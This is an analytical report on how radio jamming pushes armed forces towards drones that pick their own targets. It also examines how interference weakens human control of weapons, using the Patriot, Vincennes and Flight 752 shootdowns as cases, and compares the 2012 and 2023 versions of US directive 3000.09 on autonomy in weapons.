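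The evidence for earlier claims is even weaker. lrytas.lt's *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) cites a 2021 UN report suggesting that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked people by itself in Libya, and 2023 reports that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles without help. Nobody confirmed any deaths in either case.

In a demonstration in September 2026, a Swedish drone picked its own target inside an area a person had drawn on a map and bombed it (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). In a British trial in Wales, a swarm of eight quadcopters found and tracked a mock armoured column, but needed an operator's permission before its simulated attack (Izvestia Kiev, citing The Telegraph).

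### How well can an operator stay connected?

The first premise is mostly right, because jamming is strongest near the target, where the pilot most needs the link. But remote control still works well enough for Ukraine to be building small piloted drones by the million. NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* cites a Pentagon official's estimate that the country will make six to seven million small attack drones in 2026. These are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Engineers have found several ways to keep the pilot connected, and each has drawbacks.

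A drone can be controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind it, carrying commands one way and video the other. Radio jamming doesn't affect the link, and trees and hills don't block the signal. The pilot sees the target up to the moment of impact. Bare fibre weighs roughly 65 grams a kilometre, so 10 kilometres of it weighs about 0.65 kilograms without the spool, a third of the load for a drone that can lift two kilograms. Doubling the range takes two-thirds. The cable can also snag. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, mentions pictures of treetops in Ukraine littered with used fibre.

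A fibre drone also needs a pilot for every flight, which matters to an army short of people. But according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*, a fibre-optic drone from a British and a Ukrainian company scored a near-perfect 99.3 in the first round of an American buying competition. Drones had to find stationary targets up to 10 kilometres away. The organisers used no jamming, so the score did not reflect the drone's main advantage, its resistance to jamming.

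**Changing frequency.** Drones can move to a band that the local jammers don't cover, and some new Ukrainian models have interchangeable radio units so that crews can switch quickly. The side doing the jamming then has to catch up, which can take a while. The Ukrainian officer "Secret" told The Kyiv Independent that he once needed about 150 units of some equipment and waited ten or eleven months for twelve. In the same article, Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, warns that "any advantage you get is temporary". *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes how pilots were already looking for momentary gaps in the jamming a year earlier.

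A second drone can act as a relay, passing on signals from closer and higher up. Gosselin-Malo also reports a rise in "motherships", larger drones that work with small FPV drones and can carry them nearer the target. The relay's own link to the operator limits how much it helps. In the earlier free-space example, with the operator and jammer 10 kilometres apart, the jamming was 81 times as strong as the commands once the drone was a kilometre from the jammer. With a relay hovering two kilometres behind the drone, that falls to four times. But the relay is seven kilometres from the operator and only three from the jammer, so the jamming it receives is about five times as strong as the commands. Radios that tolerate some jamming could cope with four or five times much more easily than with 81. The crew also has to keep two aircraft in the air, and the enemy can shoot at both.

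The Hornet, an attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy and used by Ukraine, connects to its pilot through Starlink. Its antenna points up, away from jammers on the ground, but it can lose the satellites in a steep dive or a sharp turn. The drone therefore needs target lock to steer itself over the last stretch, even when there is no jamming.

Russia fits Gerans and other drones with Kometa units, satellite receivers that better resist interference. Ukrainian intelligence identified 37 foreign components in these units in October 2026 and said that sanctions were causing supply problems. If Russia can't get enough of them, navigating by camera becomes more attractive, because the computers it needs are cheap civilian products.

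None of these methods keeps a pilot in contact everywhere, but together they mean the premise is only partly true. Jamming makes links costly and intermittent, though it seldom rules them out along a whole front.

### Do drones with onboard guidance hit more often?

The second premise needs a comparison between similar drones with and without onboard guidance, in the same jamming, against similar targets. No public source has one. The figures that exist are these:

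| Who and when | Without onboard guidance | With onboard guidance |
|---|---|---|
| AI lead at Brave1, October 2024 | 30–50% for most FPV units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a forecast) |
| One combat mission in Kharkiv region, 2025 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| President of Shield AI, June 2026 | Not given | 75% or more |
| Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, September 2026 | Not tested | Six of seven makers hit at least twice in three attempts |

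The 2024 figures come from Max Makarchuk, then AI lead at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster. He gave them to Reuters and blamed jamming for most of the misses. The figures are now two years old, and the 80% that people still quote was a prediction.

Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, which retells a New York Times report, describes a combat mission near the village of Borysivka. Russian jamming stopped two ordinary drones sent against a building where a Russian drone team was hiding. Another pilot made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. He selected the target and pressed a button. The crew lost contact on the way in, and the drone adjusted its course and hit the building. Whether it hit any soldiers is unknown. The mission shows how jamming can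 favour autonomous weapons, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often they succeed. The maker counted more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025 but didn't say how many succeeded.

Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* quotes the Shield AI figure, which applies to weapons using the company's own software in real conflicts. The figure comes from the software's seller, without a comparison.

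The best recent evidence is the Ukrainian trial described in Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Each drone flew two kilometres, locked onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and attacked with the pilot's hands off the controls. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass.

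A system that hits with probability $p$ passes with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A system that truly hits 75% of the time has an 84% chance of passing, close to the share of companies that passed, six out of seven. But seven companies is a small sample, and the result fits any typical hit rate from a little over half to about nine in ten. Even if every system hit only half the time, six or more would pass in one trial out of 16. The published rules don't mention jamming, though a pilot who lets go of the controls imitates its main effect. They also don't mention piloted drones flying the same course for comparison.

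The defence ministry also said that the number of hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. That number rises when units use more drones, and Savanevskyi, citing Brave1, said that the use of drones with autonomy had also risen tenfold in half a year. If both statements are right, the hit rate may not have changed.

In LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (June 2026), the ministry's new AI centre, A1, said it was still working out with combat units how to measure what AI adds to strikes. The mechanism is sound, and soldiers keep asking for the technology, which is some evidence that it helps them, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

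### Do armed forces adopt whatever works?

Jamming does largely push armed forces towards target lock. Six makers received purchase recommendations after the September trial, and Ukrainian units already use more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision. Soldiers decide for each mission whether to switch target lock on. Adoption still takes time because, according to Savanevskyi, most units wait for someone else to try a new tool first.

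Ukraine has not adopted onboard target choice in the same way, even though it was short of soldiers and facing heavy jamming, the conditions in which the argument predicts quick adoption. By Kokhanovskyi's account the test near Bakhmut succeeded, but it remained a one-off because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his soldiers use automatic lock and tracking but always keep an operator involved because of the laws of war and the risk to civilians.

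Ukraine's ban may not last. Kokhanovskyi said that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax it, and 24tv reports that he would very much like them to. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Either the ban allows tests or Ukraine has already begun to relax it. Russia appears to have no comparable rule, and Savanevskyi argues that Moscow will ignore any general agreement. If he is right, the pressure on Ukraine will come more from Russia adopting autonomous weapons first than from jamming.

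Money and bureaucracy also affect adoption. The British swarm had made more than 200 test flights by May 2026, but its developer was still waiting for the defence ministry to decide on funding.

### Does less need for a link mean less human control?

Jamming does not necessarily require weapons to choose their own targets, because a person can choose the target before the link fails. A planner can pick a bridge before launch, and a pilot can pick a truck and lock on to it if the link lasts until the final few hundred metres. How much control that leaves over the last seconds is a separate question. Jamming creates a need for onboard target choice mainly when the drone has to search for a moving target where no working link reaches.

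A drone cut off by jamming could still return to its operator for a decision. Corbett proposes giving drones a version of commander's intent, the short statement of purpose and key tasks that lets American soldiers carry on when they lose touch with headquarters. In his example, jamming cuts off several reconnaissance drones, which then follow preset tasks and visit a list of areas in order, looking for the enemy systems on a ranked list. A drone that finds one estimates its coordinates, flies back towards its operator until the link returns, and reports. A person then decides what to do. This takes time, and the target may have moved by then. Corbett also says that no single military drone yet combines the necessary parts.

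The Zaporizhzhia attack fits the usual argument less well, because a petrol station doesn't move and a person could have programmed its coordinates. The drone probably used onboard recognition for accuracy. Without satellite navigation, a drone may arrive tens of metres off, and recognising a propane tank lets it correct the error. Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul* notes that autonomous guidance can be more precise than preset coordinates. If accuracy was the reason, then jamming satellite signals can also lead to onboard target choice, a possibility the usual argument leaves out.

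Armed forces also have reasons to adopt autonomous weapons that don't depend on jamming. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and automation could let a few operators handle many drones. It also shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it. A drone that never transmits is harder for listening stations to detect.

### Who expects full autonomy, and who doesn't want it

Savanevskyi thinks nobody can now stop the move to autonomous weapons. He compares autonomy to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and says jamming becomes pointless as a defence once a drone needs no contact with its operator. His company sells guidance modules, so he has an interest in this forecast. Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* quotes Fedorov, who expects the next stage to be autonomous weapons that attack targets, followed by "AI-based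 autonomous drones" fighting one another.

Many of the people closest to the technology want or expect humans to keep control, at least in the near future. Terekh, whose company makes long-range strike drones, believes that a human should make the final decision. Another expert told UNN that the operator would not disappear in the short or even the medium term, because a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself might develop a fault and then threaten its own side or civilians. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the A1 centre, said in an Associated Press interview summarised by Kompyuternoye Obozreniye that the goal was battlefield effectiveness rather than "100% autonomy". Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, argues that human control is still more effective and more ethical.

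These claims are partly about present technology and could soon be out of date. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that today's software compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't understand a situation as an operator would. Better onboard models would weaken that objection but not the moral one. The optimists' forecasts have not been reliable either. The Fourth Law had forecast fully autonomous drones by the end of 2026, but when LB.ua asked in October whether that forecast still stood, Savanevskyi said he couldn't comment.

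## In what ways can interference weaken human control?

People can lose control of a weapon even if it never chooses a target by itself. Human control has three parts. People must know what the weapon will attack, which requires an accurate picture of the scene. They must decide whether it should attack, which requires time and the authority to refuse. They must also be able to stop it, which requires a link to the weapon or to whoever is about to fire it. Interference can damage one of these parts without affecting the others.

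Human control is often weak even without interference. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air defence systems and several accidents involving such systems. They conclude that automation has turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, who may have only seconds to overrule the machine. They argue that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system picks targets, where it tends to fail, and the situation around them. Operators must also be able to question the machine's choice and abort.

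Interference can weaken human control in at least five ways. It can block an order to abort or corrupt the information people use to make decisions. It can lead commanders to hand over authority before launch. Some electronic threats also require a response before anyone can approve it, and a misidentified radar can become a target.

### Losing the chance to stop an attack

Suppose two drones fly at 25 metres a second. One has locked on to a truck its pilot chose, and jamming cuts contact 8 seconds before impact. The other is searching an area for trucks to attack and is out of contact for 20 minutes.

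| | Target lock | Searching weapon |
|---|---|---|
| What a person chose | One truck | An area and a type of target |
| Time without contact | 8 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Distance flown without a veto | 200 metres | 30 kilometres |
| How far a pedestrian could walk in that time | 12 metres | 1.8 kilometres |
| How far a car could drive at 50 km/h | About 110 metres | About 17 kilometres |

In the target-lock case, the pilot loses less than 8 seconds of useful control. If a pilot needs two seconds to notice a child beside the truck and react, and the drone needs another two to swerve 10 metres aside, the last four seconds are too late to prevent the impact even over a perfect link. The jamming therefore removes about four seconds in which the pilot could have called off the strike.

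For the searching weapon, nearly all of the 20 minutes would have been usable. If its camera covers a strip 400 metres wide, it searches 12 square kilometres, and at two vehicles per square kilometre it encounters 24. Software that mistakes an ordinary vehicle for a target 2% of the time has a 38% chance of making at least one mistake among 24 vehicles. An operator with a working link might catch the mistake.

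Interference can also cut off a weapon's operator from a commander at headquarters who could stop an attack. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Bode and Watts cite the Iranian account, in which the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to get authorisation to fire, but the request did not get through because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. With about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, the operator fired.

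That account comes from the force responsible and leaves open whether anyone was jamming. But either cause would have had the same effect, and the operator evidently did not treat the lack of an answer as a refusal.

One safeguard is to decide in advance what a weapon or its crew should do if contact is lost before an attack is approved. If the rule is to hold fire, a drone that loses contact with its pilot will usually only miss an opportunity. An air defence crew following the same rule might let a real missile through, so the right default depends on what the weapon is for. Another safeguard is to make permission expire. If the searching weapon lost its permission to attack after two minutes without contact, it could travel only 3 kilometres while permitted to attack, instead of 30. The same limit would not affect the drone that had locked on to a truck.

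### Judging from bad information

A link that works badly can be more dangerous than one that has failed, because the operator still has a picture to act on. If video reaches the pilot one second late and commands take another half-second to reach the drone, a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 15 metres between the moment shown on the screen and the drone's response. A pilot can learn to allow for a steady delay, but on-and-off jamming may keep changing it. Spoofing may also make the map show the drone over the wrong village.

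Interference that makes a system lose a track and pick it up again could confuse operators about which aircraft they are watching. Similar confusion has occurred when the sensors were working and nobody was jamming. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing 290 people. Bode and Watts describe how the ship's combat system had automatically changed the airliner's track number, the label that identified it on the displays. The old number then went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change and was told that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. Another American ship, USS Sides, analysed the same radar data and did not fire.

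#### Did interference cause the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

The American Patriot system uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies each track. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. These were two of 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Some accounts suggest that interference between radars caused the shootdowns, but the official reviews support this only weakly.

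The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, covering models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them.

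The battery also sent the Tornado an identification signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically with a code. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification mode. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also blamed the missing reply.

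The British summary lists eight contributory factors, including a poor communications link but not interference. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Jamming could have the same effect as the missing equipment, and could also block an identification reply. A crew that treats a missing reply as evidence of an enemy would then be more likely to fire on its own side.

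The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while a later US Army study estimated under ten seconds.

The F/A-18 case is less clear. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of its inquiry. On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to air defence headquarters, which labelled it as one. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and headquarters ordered two missiles fired. The summary did not explain why operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile.

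Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if their mistakes are unrelated. If each mistakes a friendly jet for a missile once in 100 cases, and the errors are independent, both will do so together once in 10,000 cases. But a flaw in their shared software, or interference affecting both radars, could cause both to make the same mistake, and the second report would then add almost no evidence.

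The main official support for the interference theory comes from the Army command responsible for the Patriots. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the command described a battlefield so crowded with electronics that signals interfered with one another and confused radars and communications. The command said this could have contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown and recommended studying the problem.

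Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* proposes that two similar radars, in the same mode and tracking the same aircraft, could create a "ghost" missile. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. Suppose a second radar, equally far from the aircraft, sends its pulse 100 microseconds after the first. If the first radar mistakes the echo of that pulse for its own, it places a target 15 kilometres beyond the real one. If the gap between the two radars' pulses then shrinks by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost approaches at 1.5 kilometres a second, about the speed of a short-range ballistic missile. This would explain how a plane could look like something much faster, but it does not show that this happened on 2 April.

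Stray signals had caused false alarms in Patriot batteries before. In the first week of the 1991 Gulf War, the batteries fired 22 to 24 missiles at targets that did not exist, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. The signals came from American equipment, including radar aircraft, jamming pods on fighters, and communications systems. They entered through the unshielded backs of the radars, and flawed software processed them as threats. The Army fixed the problem with new software and makeshift covers.

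The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls behind the 2003 incidents. The identification system performed very poorly, the air defence systems shared too little information, and the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board counted nine missile engagements amid about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have given 41 false warnings and nine real ones, so about four in five warnings would have been wrong.

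The board's public summary doesn't mention interference between radars, but it says there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and the full report is classified. So the published reviews give interference no role in the Tornado case and treat it as a possible but unproven factor in the F/A-18 case.

#### How crews perform when the network fails

Poor training made both accidents more likely. Hawley (2007) reviewed them for the Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this. The Army taught them to react quickly and trust the system without question. Army investigators criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement.

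Hawley's team then took part in a test of new Patriot software in about 2006. The Army had also given firing decisions to a new, larger team at battalion headquarters, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough. During the test, the network still dropped connections and lost or mismatched tracks, and friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq remained far too common.

This test is useful evidence about crews working with broken links, but it could not show how much harm the links did because the crews had not reached their training goals beforehand. Hawley considered this problem serious enough to undermine the results. A controlled experiment would give equally trained crews the same scenarios with a steady network, a delayed one and one that kept failing, and compare their mistakes. It should also include some real threats, since a crew that never fires would otherwise appear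 to make no mistakes.

Some safeguards could be added before such an experiment. Displays could show how old each piece of information is and which sensor it came from, so that a crew would know when two reports rested on the same data. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and, according to Hawley, training them on confusing scenarios with surprises. The U.S. Army added satellite radio links at battalion command posts and improved the software that classifies aircraft and matches tracks, according to its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

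### Handing over authority before launch

A commander who expects the link to fail may set a weapon's area, time limit, permitted kinds of target and conditions for breaking off in advance. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator, so people could make decisions only before it took off.

Authorizing attacks in advance can weaken human control even over weapons that are not jammed. Suppose a commander sends ten weapons into an area where jamming is likely and allows all of them to attack without further approval. If jamming cuts off only six, the other four still attack without approval, although an operator could have checked their targets. The obvious remedy is to require each weapon to request approval whenever its link works.

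Information also goes out of date. If a reconnaissance drone surveys a town an hour before an attack, a bridge it recorded will still be there when the weapon arrives, but the cars may have left, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a two-kilometre area in less than two and a half minutes. Approving the destruction of the bridge in advance is therefore much closer to an ordinary human decision than approving attacks on any military vehicle in the town. A person can also check beforehand whether the bridge usually carries civilian traffic and choose a quiet hour, but can't inspect a vehicle that the weapon has yet to find.

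*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" as a way to keep people morally and legally responsible for autonomous weapons. It suggests thinking of control partly as command. A commander sets a patrol's limits and answers for the orders without directing every movement. Written directives could likewise set a weapon's limits and show afterwards who had authorised what.

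This helps with responsibility, which is the proposal's main concern, but it doesn't restore anyone's ability to stop an attack. A patrol leader who finds a school where the map shows a barracks can recognise that the order no longer makes sense, whereas a weapon can respond only to what its software can detect and its instructions cover.

The limits therefore matter more than the form of the directive. A short time limit reduces the chance that the scene has changed, and a small area reduces the number of unexpected objects. Planners can also restrict the weapon to targets that are hard to confuse with civilian ones. Planners need to review these limits from time to time, because the authority given to a weapon tends to grow in small steps. Hawley describes how the Patriot changed over about 25 years from manual to mostly automatic operation under supervision, while training and procedures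 lagged behind.

### Responses too fast to approve

A person can't approve or reject each jamming response when radars change their behaviour within milliseconds. BAE Systems, which sells automatic electronic warfare equipment, describes its supervision as "human on the loop", meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches. If such a system chooses a new response every 10 milliseconds and its supervisor needs two seconds to notice a mistake and switch it off, it will have acted 200 times by then.

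Mistaken jamming seldom kills anyone directly, but it can weaken human control of other weapons. If an automatic jammer on a ship blocks a friendly drone's frequency, the drone's pilot may lose the ability to call off an attack, even though nobody decided that should happen.

BAE Systems says its systems are not autonomous weapons because they work under human supervision and use electronic signals. But the same page lists "kinetic counterattacks", meaning physical ones, among the responses self-protection systems can make. If an electronic system can also fire a missile, it can kill people within seconds by misreading a signal.

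In January 1991, for example, Patriot batteries launched missiles at false targets, and soldiers in those units had no part in the decision to fire. The units later switched to a manual mode in which operators decided. The Pentagon found no firing at false targets after 23 January, but software fixes and radar covers were also introduced, so the switch may be only part of the reason.

Involving a person in a decision takes time, and the time available varies greatly. In 2003, Patriot crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one type of short-range Iraqi rocket, according to the Arms Control Association. That is enough time for a trained person to make a decision, but probably not to investigate a strange reading. When a radar changes its pulses, a person has no time even to make a decision.

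A sensible safeguard is to treat jamming and firing missiles differently. People could approve a set of jamming techniques in advance and list frequencies that must not be jammed, including those of friendly drones and civilian emergency services. The system could then choose among the approved techniques at its own speed, but it would need separate approval to fire a missile. The equipment should also record which signal triggered each response, so that engineers can find errors the supervisor had no time to notice.

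### When a wrong identity becomes a wrong target

Anti-radiation weapons attack radars by detecting their transmissions and steering towards the source. The American HARM missile is usually launched from an aircraft at a radar that the aircraft has already detected. The Israeli Harpy, a drone with a warhead, can instead circle over an area until it detects a radar that matches its stored description, then dive at it. Whether a weapon like Harpy attacks therefore depends on how it identifies the emitter.

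Suppose 10 of the 100 emitters in an area belong to hostile air defences. The others might be friendly radars, airport and weather radars, and ships' navigation radars. A classifier that detects 95% of the hostile emitters and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 9.5 hostile emitters and 4.5 others on average, so about 32% of the flagged emitters are not hostile. A person told only that the classifier was "95% accurate" might expect 5%.

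| Hostile emitters among 100 | False-alarm rate | Hostile emitters flagged | Other emitters flagged | Share of flagged emitters that are not hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 10 | 5% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 10 | 15% | 9.5 | 13.5 | 59% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.9 | 4.9 | 72% |

The third row shows that if interference raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, hostile emitters would become a minority of those the classifier flags. The last row shows that even without interference, the same classifier is wrong far more often than right about the emitters it flags in an area with few hostile radars.

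A pilot, not an autonomous weapon, made a mistake of this kind in Iraq. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that on 24 March an American F-16 looking for Iraqi air defences detected a ground radar tracking it and fired a HARM at the radar. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, whose crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. According to the Army, nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says that the aircraft fired at what it "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The public accounts don't include how the aircraft's equipment had labelled the radar, so a classifier may not have been at fault.

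That attack came less than two days after another Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, mistaking it for an anti-radiation missile. The threat of such missiles makes radar crews quick to fire, because waiting may get them killed, and they can then shoot down a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken.

Open-set classifiers can help if the weapon treats "unknown" as a reason not to attack. Planners can also load a list of friendly and civilian radar positions, though it will be out of date for any radars that have moved.

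A second check, such as a camera that looks for a missile launcher, would help more. If it had the same error rates as the classifier and its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, it would pass about nine of the hostile emitters and 0.2 of the others, so only about 2% of the remaining targets would be wrong. Fog, darkness or camouflage could reduce this benefit. A second classifier working from the same distorted pulses would help much less, because the distortion could fool both.

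Even correctly identifying a hostile radar does not settle whether to attack it. The radar may be beside a hospital or on a ship in a civilian port, and its signal does not show who is nearby. A person looking at a current picture could refuse the attack. If the weapon has lost contact, the safeguard has to be a restriction on where it may attack.

### Permissions that shrink at once and return slowly

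Most of these safeguards withdraw permission when conditions get worse, which raises the question of when to restore it. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence behind it fails. The weapon should regain it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, independent sensors agree, or an operator gives fresh approval. These permissions are the actions that the software may carry out without new human input, while legal authority stays with people.

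Suppose a weapon may attack only when its position estimate is reliable and its track of the target is steady. A jammer transmits for five seconds, pauses for one and repeats. If the weapon regains permission at the first good reading, it may attack during every pause, with at most a second to recover from corrupted data. The opponent can then influence when it attacks. If the rule requires ten consecutive seconds of good readings, the weapon never regains permission under this jamming.

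Oktenli compares this to hysteresis, which keeps a thermostat from constantly switching a heater on and off. The heater might come on at 18 degrees and go off at 20. The weapon would likewise need stronger evidence to regain a permission than to keep it. No single recovery time suits every weapon, because a system defending a base against a mass missile attack can't wait as long as a drone flying near civilians.

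His proposal requires designers to list the evidence needed for each action, from navigating to attacking, so that lawyers and commanders can review the list before use. A recovered permission would apply only to the evidence that justified it, so a weapon that switched to another target, for example, would have to qualify again. Testers would then test the rule with pulsed jamming and false signals to see whether permissions shrink when they should or return too early.

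#### Would jamming create a sanctuary?

An opponent who knows that jamming makes a weapon hold its fire can jam continuously to create a sanctuary where the weapon won't attack. Oktenli replies that leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged doesn't defeat the jamming, because the weapon would still be working from bad evidence. Doing so, he writes, "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

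He also argues that the weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on the failed evidence. A drone that is no longer allowed to attack could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. It might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed. Jamming satellite navigation, for example, need not stop a drone from attacking a tank that its pilot selected and its camera can still see.

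This reply works well when jamming affects one source of evidence and others remain. It works less well when the missing evidence is a person's approval. If a commander requires an operator to confirm every attack on a vehicle in a town, and jamming prevents confirmation, the vehicles in that town are safe from this weapon. This sanctuary is a drawback of the commander's decision, but it is usually incomplete, because a jammer gives away its position by transmitting and other weapons may still reach the area.

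The slow return of permission also has a drawback that Oktenli's article doesn't work through. With a ten-second recovery rule, an opponent could keep the weapon from ever recovering permission by jamming for half a second every nine seconds, if each pulse was enough to interrupt the evidence. The jammer would be silent about 94% of the time, which saves power and makes it harder to find. With a two-second rule, it would have to transmit at least every two seconds, or about a quarter of the time, but a brief run of false data could then restore permission more easily. Designers could reduce the problem by ignoring very short interruptions to the position signal while other sensors still confirmed the weapon's position, though they would have to relax the rule that permission shrinks immediately.

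The rule can also conflict with authority granted before launch. If a weapon needs its operator's approval while the link works but may attack alone when the link fails, losing contact gives it more freedom. Under Oktenli's approach, the commander would set the widest permission in advance, and a lost link could only narrow it. The weapon might keep permission to attack a bridge that a person had already approved but lose permission to look for vehicles.

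The article contains no test results. *Research Platform* describes a testbed for Oktenli's designs, in which researchers would use noise or spoofing to make sensors less trustworthy and record when the machine loses and regains authority. These experiments could measure how often pulsed interference causes permission to be restored too early, and how often a weapon holds back when its evidence is good. The page mentions patent disclosures for the designs, so tests by other groups would be more convincing.

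## What do law and policy require when the operator loses contact?

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones, to ensure that if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The department left this rule out when it rewrote the directive in January 2023.

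### The American directive in 2012 and 2023

The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), keeps most of the older policy. The table compares the provisions most relevant to jamming.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and attack new targets | No separate rule |
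| When a weapon must stop | If it can't finish in the intended time, it ends the attack or seeks operator input | The same, but the intended area and other constraints also count |
| Opponents that tests must allow for | Adaptive adversaries | Adaptive adversaries using realistic countermeasures |
| Autonomous electronic attack | No senior review if it is non-lethal and aimed at equipment | The same exemption, without naming electronic attack |
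| Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | Not mentioned | Need senior approval unless an exemption applies |

Dropping the sentence on communications had a limited effect. In 2012 it was one of the conditions for ordinary approval. A drone that started searching for new targets after losing its link would not have met that condition and would have needed approval from three senior officials. Under the 2023 text, such a drone needs similar approval because it has an autonomous mode. Neither version bans it.

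Under the 2012 sentence, testers could simply cut the link and fail any weapon that then attacked something new. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon instead depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do. If a software fault makes a drone attack the wrong truck after it loses contact, that counts as a failure because nobody intended it. Designers must make failures unlikely, but the text no longer specifically mentions this kind.

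Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the rewrite to reporters, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, agreed that it did not radically change the policy.

### When a weapon has to end an attack

Under the 2023 text, a weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. If jamming blocks that input, the weapon must end the attack.

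Losing contact alone does not trigger this duty. In the previous section's example, a searching weapon was out of contact for 20 minutes. If the jamming starts as soon as the search begins, what the weapon must do depends on the limits its commander set.

| Commander's limits | What the weapon must do |
|---|---|
| Attack within 30 minutes, inside a set area | It may go on searching and attacking for the whole 20 minutes |
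| Attack within 10 minutes, inside a set area | Stop after 10 minutes, because it can't ask for more time |
| Attack only while an operator can watch the video | Stop at once |
| Attack inside a set area, when jamming has also blocked satellite navigation | Stop, unless it can work out its position in another way |

The third limit is stricter than the 2012 sentence, which let a weapon still attack targets a person had already selected, but it applies only if a commander chooses to set it.

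Spoofing is harder to deal with, because a weapon that accepts a false position inside its permitted area will not be triggered to stop. The directive covers this case only through the general duty to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". Under that definition, minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

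The American directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though people often describe American policy that way. A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target, even if nobody can reach the weapon afterwards.

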